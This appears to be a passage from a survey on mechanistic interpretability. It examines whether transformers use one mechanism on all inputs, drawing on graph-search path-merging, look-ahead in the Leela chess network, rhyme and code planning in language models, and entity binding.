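High accuracy at every lookahead does not show how the balanced-trained network finds its answers. Saparov and colleagues proposed that it uses an algorithm called path-merging. In this algorithm, the network stores a set of reachable vertices for each vertex. In each layer, attention selects a vertex at the edge of this set and merges that vertex's own set into the first. For example, if the set for vertex 1 contains 3, and the set for 3 contains 5, then the merged set for 1 also contains 5.

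These sets can reach twice as far after each merge. On a chain of eight edges, they extend one step at first, then two, four and eight, so three rounds of merging replace eight single steps. The network does this for all vertices in parallel. It can also run the search backwards by storing, for each vertex, the vertices that lead to it.

To test the proposal, the researchers reconstructed the network's computation separately for each input:

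1. They run the network and record its activations, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, they change individual attention weights, to zero or to a large value. They keep the operations whose change clearly weakens the network's answer.
3. They work back through the earlier layers and keep every operation whose change affects the answer or an operation they have already kept.
4. For each of these operations, they alter the input, by replacing a vertex with an unused one or erasing the information about a position, to find out which parts of the input the operation depends on.
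5. They link the operations into a chain from input to output and drop those that don't connect.

An input counts as explained if this chain contains path-merging for the whole route. This means that for every vertex on the path from the start to the goal, an unbroken sequence of merges carries information from that vertex's token to the final position, where the network produces its answer. Unlike an interchange intervention test, the method does not need a fixed alignment between variables and neurons, and it shows whether each individual input is explained.

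The researchers analysed 2,000 inputs, 100 naive graphs and 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19. These are the shares that path-merging explained:

| Test graphs | Trained on naive | Trained on balanced | Trained on balanced, L ≤ 12 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 97% | 100% | 5% |
| L = 1 | 100% | 99% | 76% | 5% |
| L = 4 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| L = 5 | 88% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
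| L = 9 | 59% | 95% | 97% | 0% |
| L = 14 | 44% | 96% | 97% | 0% |
| L = 19 | 67% | 92% | 84% | 0% |

In an untrained control network with random weights, the method detected path-merging on 5% of the easiest inputs and on none with a lookahead above 1, so it does not detect the algorithm in every transformer. In the network trained on all lookaheads, it detected path-merging on at least 92% of inputs in every stratum. Combined with the network's high accuracy, this is good evidence that the network searches on hard inputs as well as easy ones.

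The figures for the naive-trained network are harder to interpret. At lookahead 5, path-merging explains 88% of inputs, but the network answers only 26% correctly, so on at least roughly 60% of inputs the merges are present and the answer is wrong. This can happen because the criterion requires only that information about the path reach the final position and influence the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A network could gather that information and then fail to use it to choose the right branch. An interchange intervention is a stricter test here because it also checks the answer.

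The quality of the merges also varies. The researchers call a merge maximal if it combines the largest sets available at that layer. In the naive-trained network, the share of maximal merges drops from 47% at lookahead 4 to 23% at lookahead 5, where accuracy collapses. But this share doesn't reliably predict failure either. In the network trained up to lookahead 12, it stays between 77% and 80% from lookahead 13 to 19, while accuracy falls from 99% to 50%. Saparov and colleagues explain that this network has more layers than its training graphs require, so training doesn't push it toward maximal merges.

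That network answers every graph with a lookahead of 1 correctly, but path-merging explains only 76% of them, and with a sample of 100 the gap is too large to be chance. In these graphs an edge joins the start to the goal, so a network could check for that edge and output the goal. This network may do that on some inputs, or the method may have missed merges whose effects fell below its thresholds. Path-merging explains all 100 of the naive graphs, which are also easy, so easiness alone doesn't account for the gap.

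The reconstruction discards operations that don't fit the algorithm, so it cannot rule out such shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path-merging on some inputs. "Explained" therefore means that path-merging is present, even if something else also contributes to the answer.

### A shallow rule beside the main mechanism

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) had already found a mixture of this kind in a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees. Each tree has 16 vertices, each with at most two children. The network has to produce the path from the root to a goal at the tip of a branch, one vertex at a time. It produced the exact path on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

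The network's main mechanism is backward chaining. The first layer links each vertex to the one above it, and each later layer climbs one more level up from the goal, so six layers can cover five edges. When the goal is further away, the network also climbs from several other vertices in parallel, stores the partial paths at token positions that carry no useful information, and joins paths that overlap.

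The last two layers also apply a much simpler rule that raises the score of any child of the current vertex that has children of its own. Every edge that does not leave the current vertex lowers the score of the vertex it enters and raises the score of the vertex it comes from. For most vertices inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. The edges into the current vertex's children do not lower their scores, so the children that have children of their own gain on balance. Brinkmann and colleagues describe this as a heuristic fallback for when backward chaining is not enough.

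This rule doesn't use the goal's location. It picks the right child when the wrong one is a dead end, which is exactly a lookahead of 1, but it can't choose between two children that both lead further. It works well on long paths because they use up most of the 16 vertices and leave few for side branches, so the wrong child is often a dead end. The rule is therefore most useful on paths too long for backward chaining to cover. If researchers sorted these trees by path length, the shallow rule could solve many in the "hard" group.

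Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account with causal scrubbing and reported the results by path length. They replaced each layer's output with its output on another tree that has the same vertex at the level the layer supposedly reaches. For paths of up to five edges, this preserved close to 100% of the network's performance. On longer paths, the first four layers fitted the account but the last two did not, and replacing their outputs made the network confidently wrong. Errors that cancel in the mean are less of a concern here than in the earlier examples, because the network makes few mistakes.

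A second experiment replaced the stored partial paths. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, a minimal effect at five steps and a significant effect beyond that. Even for the more distant goals, the partial paths did not fully determine the prediction, and Brinkmann and colleagues name the shallow rule as one of the other influences. The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, so the network may behave somewhat differently on other orderings.

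### What happens beyond the depth limit

The number of layers limits how far a network can search in a single pass, whether the search's reach grows by one step per layer or doubles. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) reports that a three-layer transformer that follows chains of facts is perfect on three-step problems but scores 46.1% on four-step and 25.1% on five-step ones. According to the paper's theory, such a network can solve a four-step problem only if the facts appear in certain orders, so it may be able to solve one problem but not another of the same length.

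Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, specify what a network could do past its limit. They prove that for every k of 3 or more, some k-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search with a look-ahead horizon of

H = 1 + 2^(k−3).

Depth-first search follows one branch until it ends, then backtracks and tries another. The horizon H is 2 steps for three-layer networks, 3 for four layers, 5 for five and 9 for six. Before each move, the network checks whether any unvisited neighbour lies within H − 1 steps of the target. If so, it moves to the first such neighbour in numerical order. Otherwise it moves to the first unvisited neighbour, or backtracks if there is none.

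When the target is beyond the horizon, the network's choice of neighbour therefore depends on how the vertices happen to be numbered. The network can still find the target eventually, because it outputs each move and can backtrack. But if a test scored only the first move, as Saparov and colleagues' task does, the network would be right beyond the horizon only by chance. A high-level model whose only rule is "choose a neighbour that leads to the target" would be accurate within the horizon but often wrong beyond it. A correct model would also need the numbering rule and the condition that triggers it.

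The theorem shows that such networks exist, but it does not show that trained networks work this way or are limited to the same horizon. Ma and Sojoudi's training result covers only a two-layer model whose first layer is fixed. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network scored 97% on graphs whose goal was 20 steps away, more than twice the constructed horizon of 9. The horizon also differs from lookahead. If the goal is beyond the horizon but every wrong neighbour is a dead end, the lookahead is still 1.

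*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the path lengths that a simplified transformer with nonnegative weights can reliably handle. The transformer must identify which pairs of vertices are connected in a graph with two-way edges. Its input is a table of numbers, A, with a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge and a 1 for each vertex paired with itself. An entry in the matrix power A^m is above zero exactly when a path of at most m steps joins the two vertices. Attention in this model multiplies three copies of its input together, so one layer can compute A³, two layers can compute A⁹, and k layers can reach 3^k steps. For any choice of nonnegative weights, the network fails on some graph that requires 3^k + 1 steps.

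This limit also affects what a network learns to do on inputs that fall within it. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks classified every pair of vertices correctly on almost all new random graphs, but they made at least one error on almost all graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains. The simplified model could have solved these graphs, because the longest path in each chain has nine steps and the two-layer limit is 3² = 9.

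They trace the failure to training graphs that exceed the limit. The matrix algorithm can't connect distant pairs in those graphs, so training strengthens a heuristic that classifies two vertices as connected if both have many edges. This is usually right on random graphs. In two separate chains, however, nearly every vertex has two edges, so edge counts can't be used to tell which chain a vertex is in.

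Ye and colleagues prove that, under symmetry conditions that trained networks approximately meet, the simplified model's weights split into an algorithmic part and a heuristic part. Both parts can contribute to the same output, so a network need not switch cleanly from search to a heuristic at some level of difficulty. When they trained only on graphs within the limit, the algorithmic part grew stronger and the networks did better on unfamiliar graphs. Saparov and colleagues' naive-trained network had the opposite problem because its training data contained too few graphs that required a long search.

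## Does a chess network look ahead in every position?

Researchers can generate a graph that requires as much lookahead as they like, but they usually have to select chess positions from real games, and the selection affects what the results can show. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which they describe as the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine combines a network with a conventional tree search, but they examined only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

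Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network works out future moves during that single pass, which they call look-ahead, or relies on heuristics, such as recognising the geometry of a knight fork. Look-ahead here is a mechanism, whereas lookahead in the previous section is a measure of an input's difficulty.

### Choosing the test positions

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle is a position from a real game with a single winning move, along with the best line of play for both sides. In the study's numbering, the solver plays the first move, the opponent replies with the second, and the solver plays the third. Every puzzle had a line of at least three moves. The researchers then applied three filters:

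- They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.
- They discarded it if Leela gave any of the solver's moves less than 50%.
- They discarded it if the weak network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, because the third move would then depend on an uncertain reply.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others were removed because the weak network could solve them. The exact thresholds are uncertain, since two later studies that build on the same code give 5% and 70% for the weak network.

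Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to choose the interventions. Their main method, activation patching, is an interchange intervention in which the base is the original position and the source is the same position with a pawn added or removed, or one piece moved. They kept alterations that made Leela stop playing the winning move but barely changed the weak network's output. These interventions therefore resemble discriminating interventions, with the weak network as the rival heuristic.

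### Patching, attention heads and probes

Leela treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so a swap can change one square in one layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about a future move on the move's target square, where the piece lands. They measured each swap's effect as the fall in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Swapping the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55.

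The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel within a layer. One head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's, where the network needs it to choose a move. A head has one attention weight for each ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

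Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece, such as the knight. The researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square. On puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations, to predict the third move's target square from the starting position. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

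Together, the three results make a strong case that look-ahead contributes to Leela's answers on these puzzles. They do not show search in the full sense, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Their patching results also differ from an IIA because they measure only how much less probable the original move becomes, not whether the network switches to a predicted move.

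### What the filters leave open

Jenner and colleagues write that they are "not claiming" that Leela uses look-ahead in every state. They point out that even human players judge many positions without calculating, and they chose puzzles on which look-ahead was especially likely. This is a sensible way to find out whether a mechanism exists. A few thousand well-chosen puzzles can show whether the network ever looks ahead, whereas a random sample might miss look-ahead if it operates on only a small share of positions.

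The published averages cover only the 2.5% of positions that passed the filters, so they can't be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead. They would be the same whether it did so in every position or only in positions like these. The weak network's results don't settle the question either. Leela may look ahead even on puzzles that the weak network solves with heuristics, and a puzzle that the weak network fails may not require look-ahead, because a larger network may have better heuristics.

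The filters also changed the mix of puzzles. The first and second moves have the same target square in 47% of the original puzzles but in 83% of the filtered ones. This typically happens when the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, and such sacrifices may be especially hard for the weak network. The effects were generally much stronger when the target squares were the same. If the mean effect is a for these puzzles and b for the rest, the mean over the filtered set is 0.83a + 0.17b. With the original proportions it would be 0.47a + 0.53b, which is lower by 0.36(a − b). This adjustment corrects for only one of the differences between the filtered and original puzzles.

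In L12H12, zeroing the single weight that supposedly carries the third move back to the first had a stronger effect on average than zeroing the other 4,095 weights, but the reverse was true when the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have another function on those puzzles. They report the two groups separately in an appendix, but the main results combine them. Because the puzzles where the squares differed make up only 17% of the data, the average hides the reversal.

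Jenner and colleagues keep only the puzzles that Leela solves. They reason that if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line, and that look-ahead along some other line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing which line it was. But this filter also removes any puzzle on which look-ahead finds the winning move and another part of the network overrides it, so look-ahead and the output agree by construction in the puzzles that remain.

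### How the mechanism varies with the position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorts the puzzles by the squares their moves land on. Each move gets a digit, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the third move lands elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. In a "122" puzzle, the third move lands on the square the opponent just moved to.

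Patching the third move's square had the largest effect in type 112 puzzles, a smaller one in type 123 and the smallest in type 122. L12H12 was the most important head in type 112 puzzles but had a weaker effect in the others, and no single head had a strong effect in type 122 or 123. Leela could be looking ahead less in those puzzles, or spreading the look-ahead over many heads. Cruz acknowledges that the methods may miss distributed effects, so the weak results do not show that Leela falls back on heuristics.

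L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In five-move puzzles, another head, L12H17, is more active when the line doesn't end in checkmate. A single average for either head would describe neither kind of position well.

Cruz also found effects for moves further ahead. The fifth move's square mattered most when the third and fourth moves shared a target square, which is the 112 pattern shifted two moves later. This suggests the network reuses one mechanism at several depths. The seventh move had only a small effect, and a probe recovered its square with low accuracy. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

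Another experiment comes closer to testing for search because it examines whether Leela considers two lines of play. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves at least 30% probability each and was confident about how each would continue. These and other conditions reduced a database of just over 4 million puzzles to 609. Swapping the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. The effects were smaller than in the single-line tests, and Cruz plots results for groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles. The experiment shows that Leela can take account of two lines, but not how often it does, because the sample was so heavily selected. Cruz also leaves open whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

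### Winning moves that the output loses

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the puzzles that the correct-answer filter had removed. They used the logit lens, which shows what move a network would output if it stopped after a given layer. For Leela, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the output stage.

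Researchers found that Leela often ranks the winning move first in an intermediate layer and then outputs a different one, and they call these cases forgotten puzzles. In one example, the winning move sacrifices a rook. Its probability is 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move leads with 40%. A second output, which estimates the chances of winning, gives the solver a 98% chance after the sacrifice and less than 1% after the safer move.

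Sandmann and colleagues applied the earlier study's difficulty filters and also required Leela to find the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the combined total, so they are not rare among hard puzzles.

A network could favour the correct move in an intermediate layer without looking ahead. Early layers often favour captures, and 78% of the winning moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. In one of the study's examples, a winning queen sacrifice has a probability of 63% after the first layer, probably because it captures a piece. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

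Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The study concludes that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles. The averages support the slightly weaker claim that it operates in many of them, because they do not show whether it operates in each one.

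The two sets differ much more in what the last layer does:

| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Winning move on top after the penultimate layer | 76.7% | 43.7% |
| Median probability of the winning move, penultimate layer | 47% | 26% |
| Median probability of the winning move, final output | 80% | 16% |

The last layer therefore helps on solved puzzles and hurts on forgotten ones. The harm seems to come mostly from its final step, a feed-forward stage that processes each square separately, because the winning move is still ranked first just before that step in 63% of forgotten puzzles.

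The training objective does not explain the failures. Leela is trained to imitate the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of them. If these positions had occurred in training, the objective would have rewarded the winning move.

### Do safety priors cause the override?

Sandmann and colleagues argue that Leela has learned a general preference for safe play, which serves it well in ordinary games but conflicts with the right move in some tactical positions. The line of play involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them Leela plays a quiet move instead. To measure the preference, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which score properties such as king safety and threats. Leela's later layers increasingly favoured moves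 that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

They then tested the explanation by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's activations. The vector came from positions in ordinary play, and it made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They chose the vector's strength and layer using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With those settings, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside the general set, while random vectors helped far less.

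This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but steering may do more than remove an override. On the general set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The study reports that steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which works out to roughly 280 and 240 puzzles. In the second group, the logit lens had found no solution for steering to restore. A more aggressive network might do better simply because puzzles reward aggressive play.

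Sandmann and colleagues address part of this concern. They checked whether their safety measures merely identify captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves, and found that this explains only part of the steering effect. In a separate experiment, they steered at layer 2 and followed the recovered puzzles through the network. About three quarters of the gain for the winning move appeared only in the final layer, as expected under the override explanation. They do not identify how the network implements the preference.

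How often the network forgets depends heavily on how the puzzles are selected. By the same arithmetic, the general set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles, or 4.5% of the total, although this count requires the whole line to be correct, not just the first move. Among the hard puzzles in the two filtered sets, the share was 27%.

### Represented, influential or decisive

The Leela experiments bear on three different claims about a future move:

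- The network represents the move. A probe tests this, but it can also find information that the network never uses.
- The representation affects the output. Patching and zeroing weights test this, because they change the representation and measure the response.
- The representation determines the output, so that the network plays the first move of the line it has worked out.

In many forgotten puzzles, the first two claims hold and the third fails. For example, the study opens with a checkmate in two where Leela gives the winning move a final probability of only 5.8%. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12, which interrupts look-ahead, reduces this to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore affects the output, but Leela fails to play the winning move whether or not the weight is zeroed.

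Log odds are good for detecting this kind of influence, but they cannot show that look-ahead decides the move. Even the average fall of 1.88 in the first study would lower a probability of 95% only to 74%, and the network would still play the same move. An IIA test would count only the chosen move. If the high-level model were that Leela plays the first move of its best line, every forgotten puzzle would count as a failure even without a swap. Removing those puzzles beforehand would raise the score without making the model more accurate.

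It is also unclear whether look-ahead decides Leela's move on the puzzles it solves. Its output always matches the best line on these puzzles because they were selected for correct answers. A heuristic could favour the same move, and look-ahead might only add to its probability. To show that look-ahead decides the move, researchers would have to replace one future line with another inside the network and check that the chosen move changes as predicted.

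### Testing ordinary positions

An unfiltered test would start with positions from ordinary games, including those that Leela gets wrong. Researchers would group the positions, for example by whether the weak network finds the best move, by target-square pattern and by whether the line ends in mate. If hard positions are as rare as in the puzzle database, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 25 of them. Researchers would therefore do better to draw an equal number from each group and then weight the results by how common each group is in play.

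For each group of positions, the test would need to measure how often the network represents a future move, how often that representation affects the output, and how often it determines the move the network chooses. These frequencies can't be calculated from the mean fall in log odds, because a strong effect in a few positions can produce the same mean as a weak effect in all of them.

Testing for look-ahead is harder in ordinary positions than in puzzles, for two practical reasons. Most positions have no single best line, so it's unclear which future move to look for. Researchers could let Leela choose a move, feed it the resulting position and repeat, but the resulting line may differ from the one Leela computes in a single pass. The existing method also requires changes to the position that affect Leela but not the weak network. In the replication, it found such a change for about 87%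 of the hard puzzles, but these changes may be rare in positions that both networks handle well.

None of the three studies reports a test of this kind. Sandmann and colleagues come closest. They report how often each layer solves the 10,000 general puzzles, grouped by difficulty rating, and track how the network's ranking of moves changes across layers in 10,000 positions from ordinary games. In most of those positions, the ranking stays far from the final one until about layer 12. These measurements show when Leela settles on a move, but the study tested for look-ahead only on the filtered puzzles.

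## Do language models use one mechanism for all inputs of a task?

A language model may handle some prompts of a task differently from others. Researchers usually study models one task at a time and look for the mechanism behind each task, but a task is only a label for a collection of prompts. Most of the evidence for such differences comes from planning, arithmetic and entity binding, which is keeping track of which things in a text belong together.

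Results about binding and arithmetic show that one score can cover several mechanisms. They can't show that a model searches on some inputs and falls back on a heuristic on others, because neither task requires a model to search through alternatives. Planning is closer to the look-ahead in chess, although in this literature it usually means only that a model has settled on a later word in advance, not that it has compared several continuations.

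### Planning and improvising

Language models write one token at a time. A model that has to end a line with a rhyme could improvise, choosing the rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme first and writing the line towards it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before writing the next line, the model already represented "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the next line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

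Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this example into a general test. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many components, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Each latent has a direction, the vector that it adds to the activations. A model is planning a future token if one latent, active at an earlier position, meets two criteria:

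- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers pass the latent's direction through the model's output stage, the future token is among the tokens it favours most.
- **Precursor influence.** When they subtract a multiple of that direction at the earlier position and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token between the next and the future one changes, and the future token disappears from the output.

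If a latent meets the first criterion but affects the output only at the step just before the token appears, the model is improvising. The second criterion is needed because a latent could promote a word long before the model generates it without affecting anything in between.

Nainani and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on short Python exercises. In one exercise the model must sort a list of pairs by their second element, which it does with an expression ending in x[1]. Just before the model writes the comma after the list's name, a latent already promotes the "1" that comes eight tokens later. If the researchers suppress that latent, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, never writes the "1", and fails the exercise.

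In a set of 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model solves, researchers classified it as planning on 13 and improvising on 11. They found no clear rule for which strategy it uses, and it even switched between the two from one token to the next.

The researchers left the other 36 exercises undecided, either because the future token already appeared in the prompt, as "for" and "(" often do in code, or because suppressing the latent produced gibberish. The true share of exercises with planning could therefore be anywhere from 22% (13 of 60) to 82% (49 of 60).

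The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model also plans, but sometimes towards the wrong token. Alternatively, the planned exercises may just be harder. If so, the mechanism varies with difficulty, and a test set of easy exercises would make it seem that the model always improvises.

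On the carrot rhyme, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No latent met both criteria at any point in the line. Some latents responded to sounds and others to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab", while those promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step. This is good evidence that the model had not chosen "habit" in advance, but it comes from a single prompt. The researchers examined only enough latents to recover 60% of the model's prediction at each step, so they would have missed a plan carried by the rest.

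### Do the studies of rhyme conflict?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report implicit planning in all 23 open models they studied, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and call it a universal mechanism.

They use steering, as in the experiments on forgotten chess puzzles. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, they take the average activation at the last word of lines ending in "-ain", subtract the average for lines ending in "-ick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. They then add this vector at one token near the end of a poem's first line and let the model write the second line. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

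That result alone can't distinguish planning from improvising. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so a model that used this word only when it reached the rhyme would respond to steering in the same way. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the second line to lead to the rhyme, those words should make the right rhyme more likely even without the first line. All 23 models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, and the rates were similar for steered lines.

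They found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered the model at the question mark from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a", the article changed before the noun appeared.

These tests show that models prepare for a later word, but they may start only shortly before it. An article comes just before its noun or close to it, and the words "bathed in a golden" suggest "light" whether or not the model chose the start of the line for the rhyme. The rates are also averages over 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family, so every model could plan on some lines and not on others. A model that planned on a third of its lines and improvised on the rest could still score above chance.

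*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) reports a stress test that looked for the site Lindsey and colleagues had found at the line break. The test covered four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. The first experiments used transcoders, which break a model's computation into latents much as sparse autoencoders do. Jacopin injected a latent for a new rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the whole line. In one version of the Gemma experiment, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change to match it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word and keeps the poem's own rhyme.

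A failure with latents might only mean that Jacopin chose the wrong ones, so the last experiment used none. Jacopin took two poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each, and copied the model's entire state at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer. When Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line, it switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying. That difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch in 1.4% of lines. It included only Gemma because the Llama model rhymed too rarely on such poems.

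The measurements in these studies are mostly compatible. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which are both larger than any model Jacopin studied. Jacopin's copying experiment also left the last word before the line break untouched, so the model could still retrieve the original rhyme from that word and prepare for it. Jacopin describes the result as a boundary condition rather than a refutation.

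Nainani and colleagues differ from Maar and colleagues mainly in what they count as a plan. Nainani's test requires a latent for a particular word, such as "habit", while Maar's accepts a representation of a sound. A model could fail Nainani's test and pass Maar's if it carried only the sound "-abit" through the line and let it influence a word or two before the end.

Jacopin also objects to how Maar and colleagues compare models. In a rerun of their method, the steering vector's length ranged from 4.0 on one Llama model to 116.1 on Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier of 1.5 produces disturbances of very different sizes. This weakens comparisons of how strongly different models plan, but it matters less for whether a given model plans at all.

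Claude 3.5 Haiku may not plan every rhyme either. According to Jacopin, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They said that either their tools had missed some latents or the model does not always plan.

### Three ways to find a bound entity

Entity binding offers a clearer view of mixed mechanisms, because researchers can build prompts on which each mechanism gives a different answer. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model should be able to say who loves pie. The earlier view was that it does this by position: it works out that pie is in the second group and retrieves the person from the second group. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine this with two other mechanisms:

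- The **positional** mechanism stores the position of the group that the question is about, and retrieves the answer from that position.
- The **lexical** mechanism stores the word in the question, such as "pie", and retrieves whatever appears with it.
- The **reflexive** mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, such as "Ann", and follows it to that word in the text.

The reflexive mechanism exists because attention in these models can only look backwards. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before "pie", so the information stored at "Ann" can't include "pie". When the question is "Who loves pie?", the model picks up a pointer back to "Ann" stored at the position of "pie", since it can't look for a name marked with "pie". This mechanism seems circular because the model needs the answer in order to find it.

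To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions. Suppose the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the source prompt's last token into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The possible outputs are:

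| What the copied activations carry | Output on the base prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Lexical: "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

The third row is ambiguous because "pie" is also the answer to the source question, so the copied activations might hold a finished answer rather than a pointer. The researchers checked this by changing the source so that Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the base prompt. If the activations held a finished answer, the model would say "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing to point to. The model did not say "cod", but it did when they copied activations from one layer later, after retrieval.

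Short lists hid this mixture for two reasons. First, the positional mechanism is strongest for the first and last groups, which make up all of a list of two and two thirds of a list of three, but only a tenth of a list of twenty. The earlier studies that explained the models' behaviour well by position alone used lists of two or three. Second, a list of two has only two possible answers, so at least two of the three mechanisms must predict the same answer under any intervention. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues intervened so that the positional mechanism and one of the others predicted the same answer, the model almost always gave that answer.

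With twenty groups, position still determined the answer at either end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model had only an approximate position to work from. Across lists of 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism weakened in the middle as the lists grew. *Bucketing the Good Apples* found a similar pattern with ten groups.

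The question determines which of the other mechanisms the model uses instead. With three items in each group, the model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its group, on the lexical one when it comes last, and on both when it is in the middle. This pattern held across nine models from three families, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### How well the mixture predicts answers

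Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a high-level model with all three mechanisms, following the approach of Pîslar and colleagues for combining causal models. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width, σ, depends on i_P, so the positional signal can blur in the middle of the list. Each 1{...} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each of the other two mechanisms raises the score of exactly one group. The weights w_lex and w_ref have a separate value for each position. With twenty groups, there are 44 numbers to fit in total.

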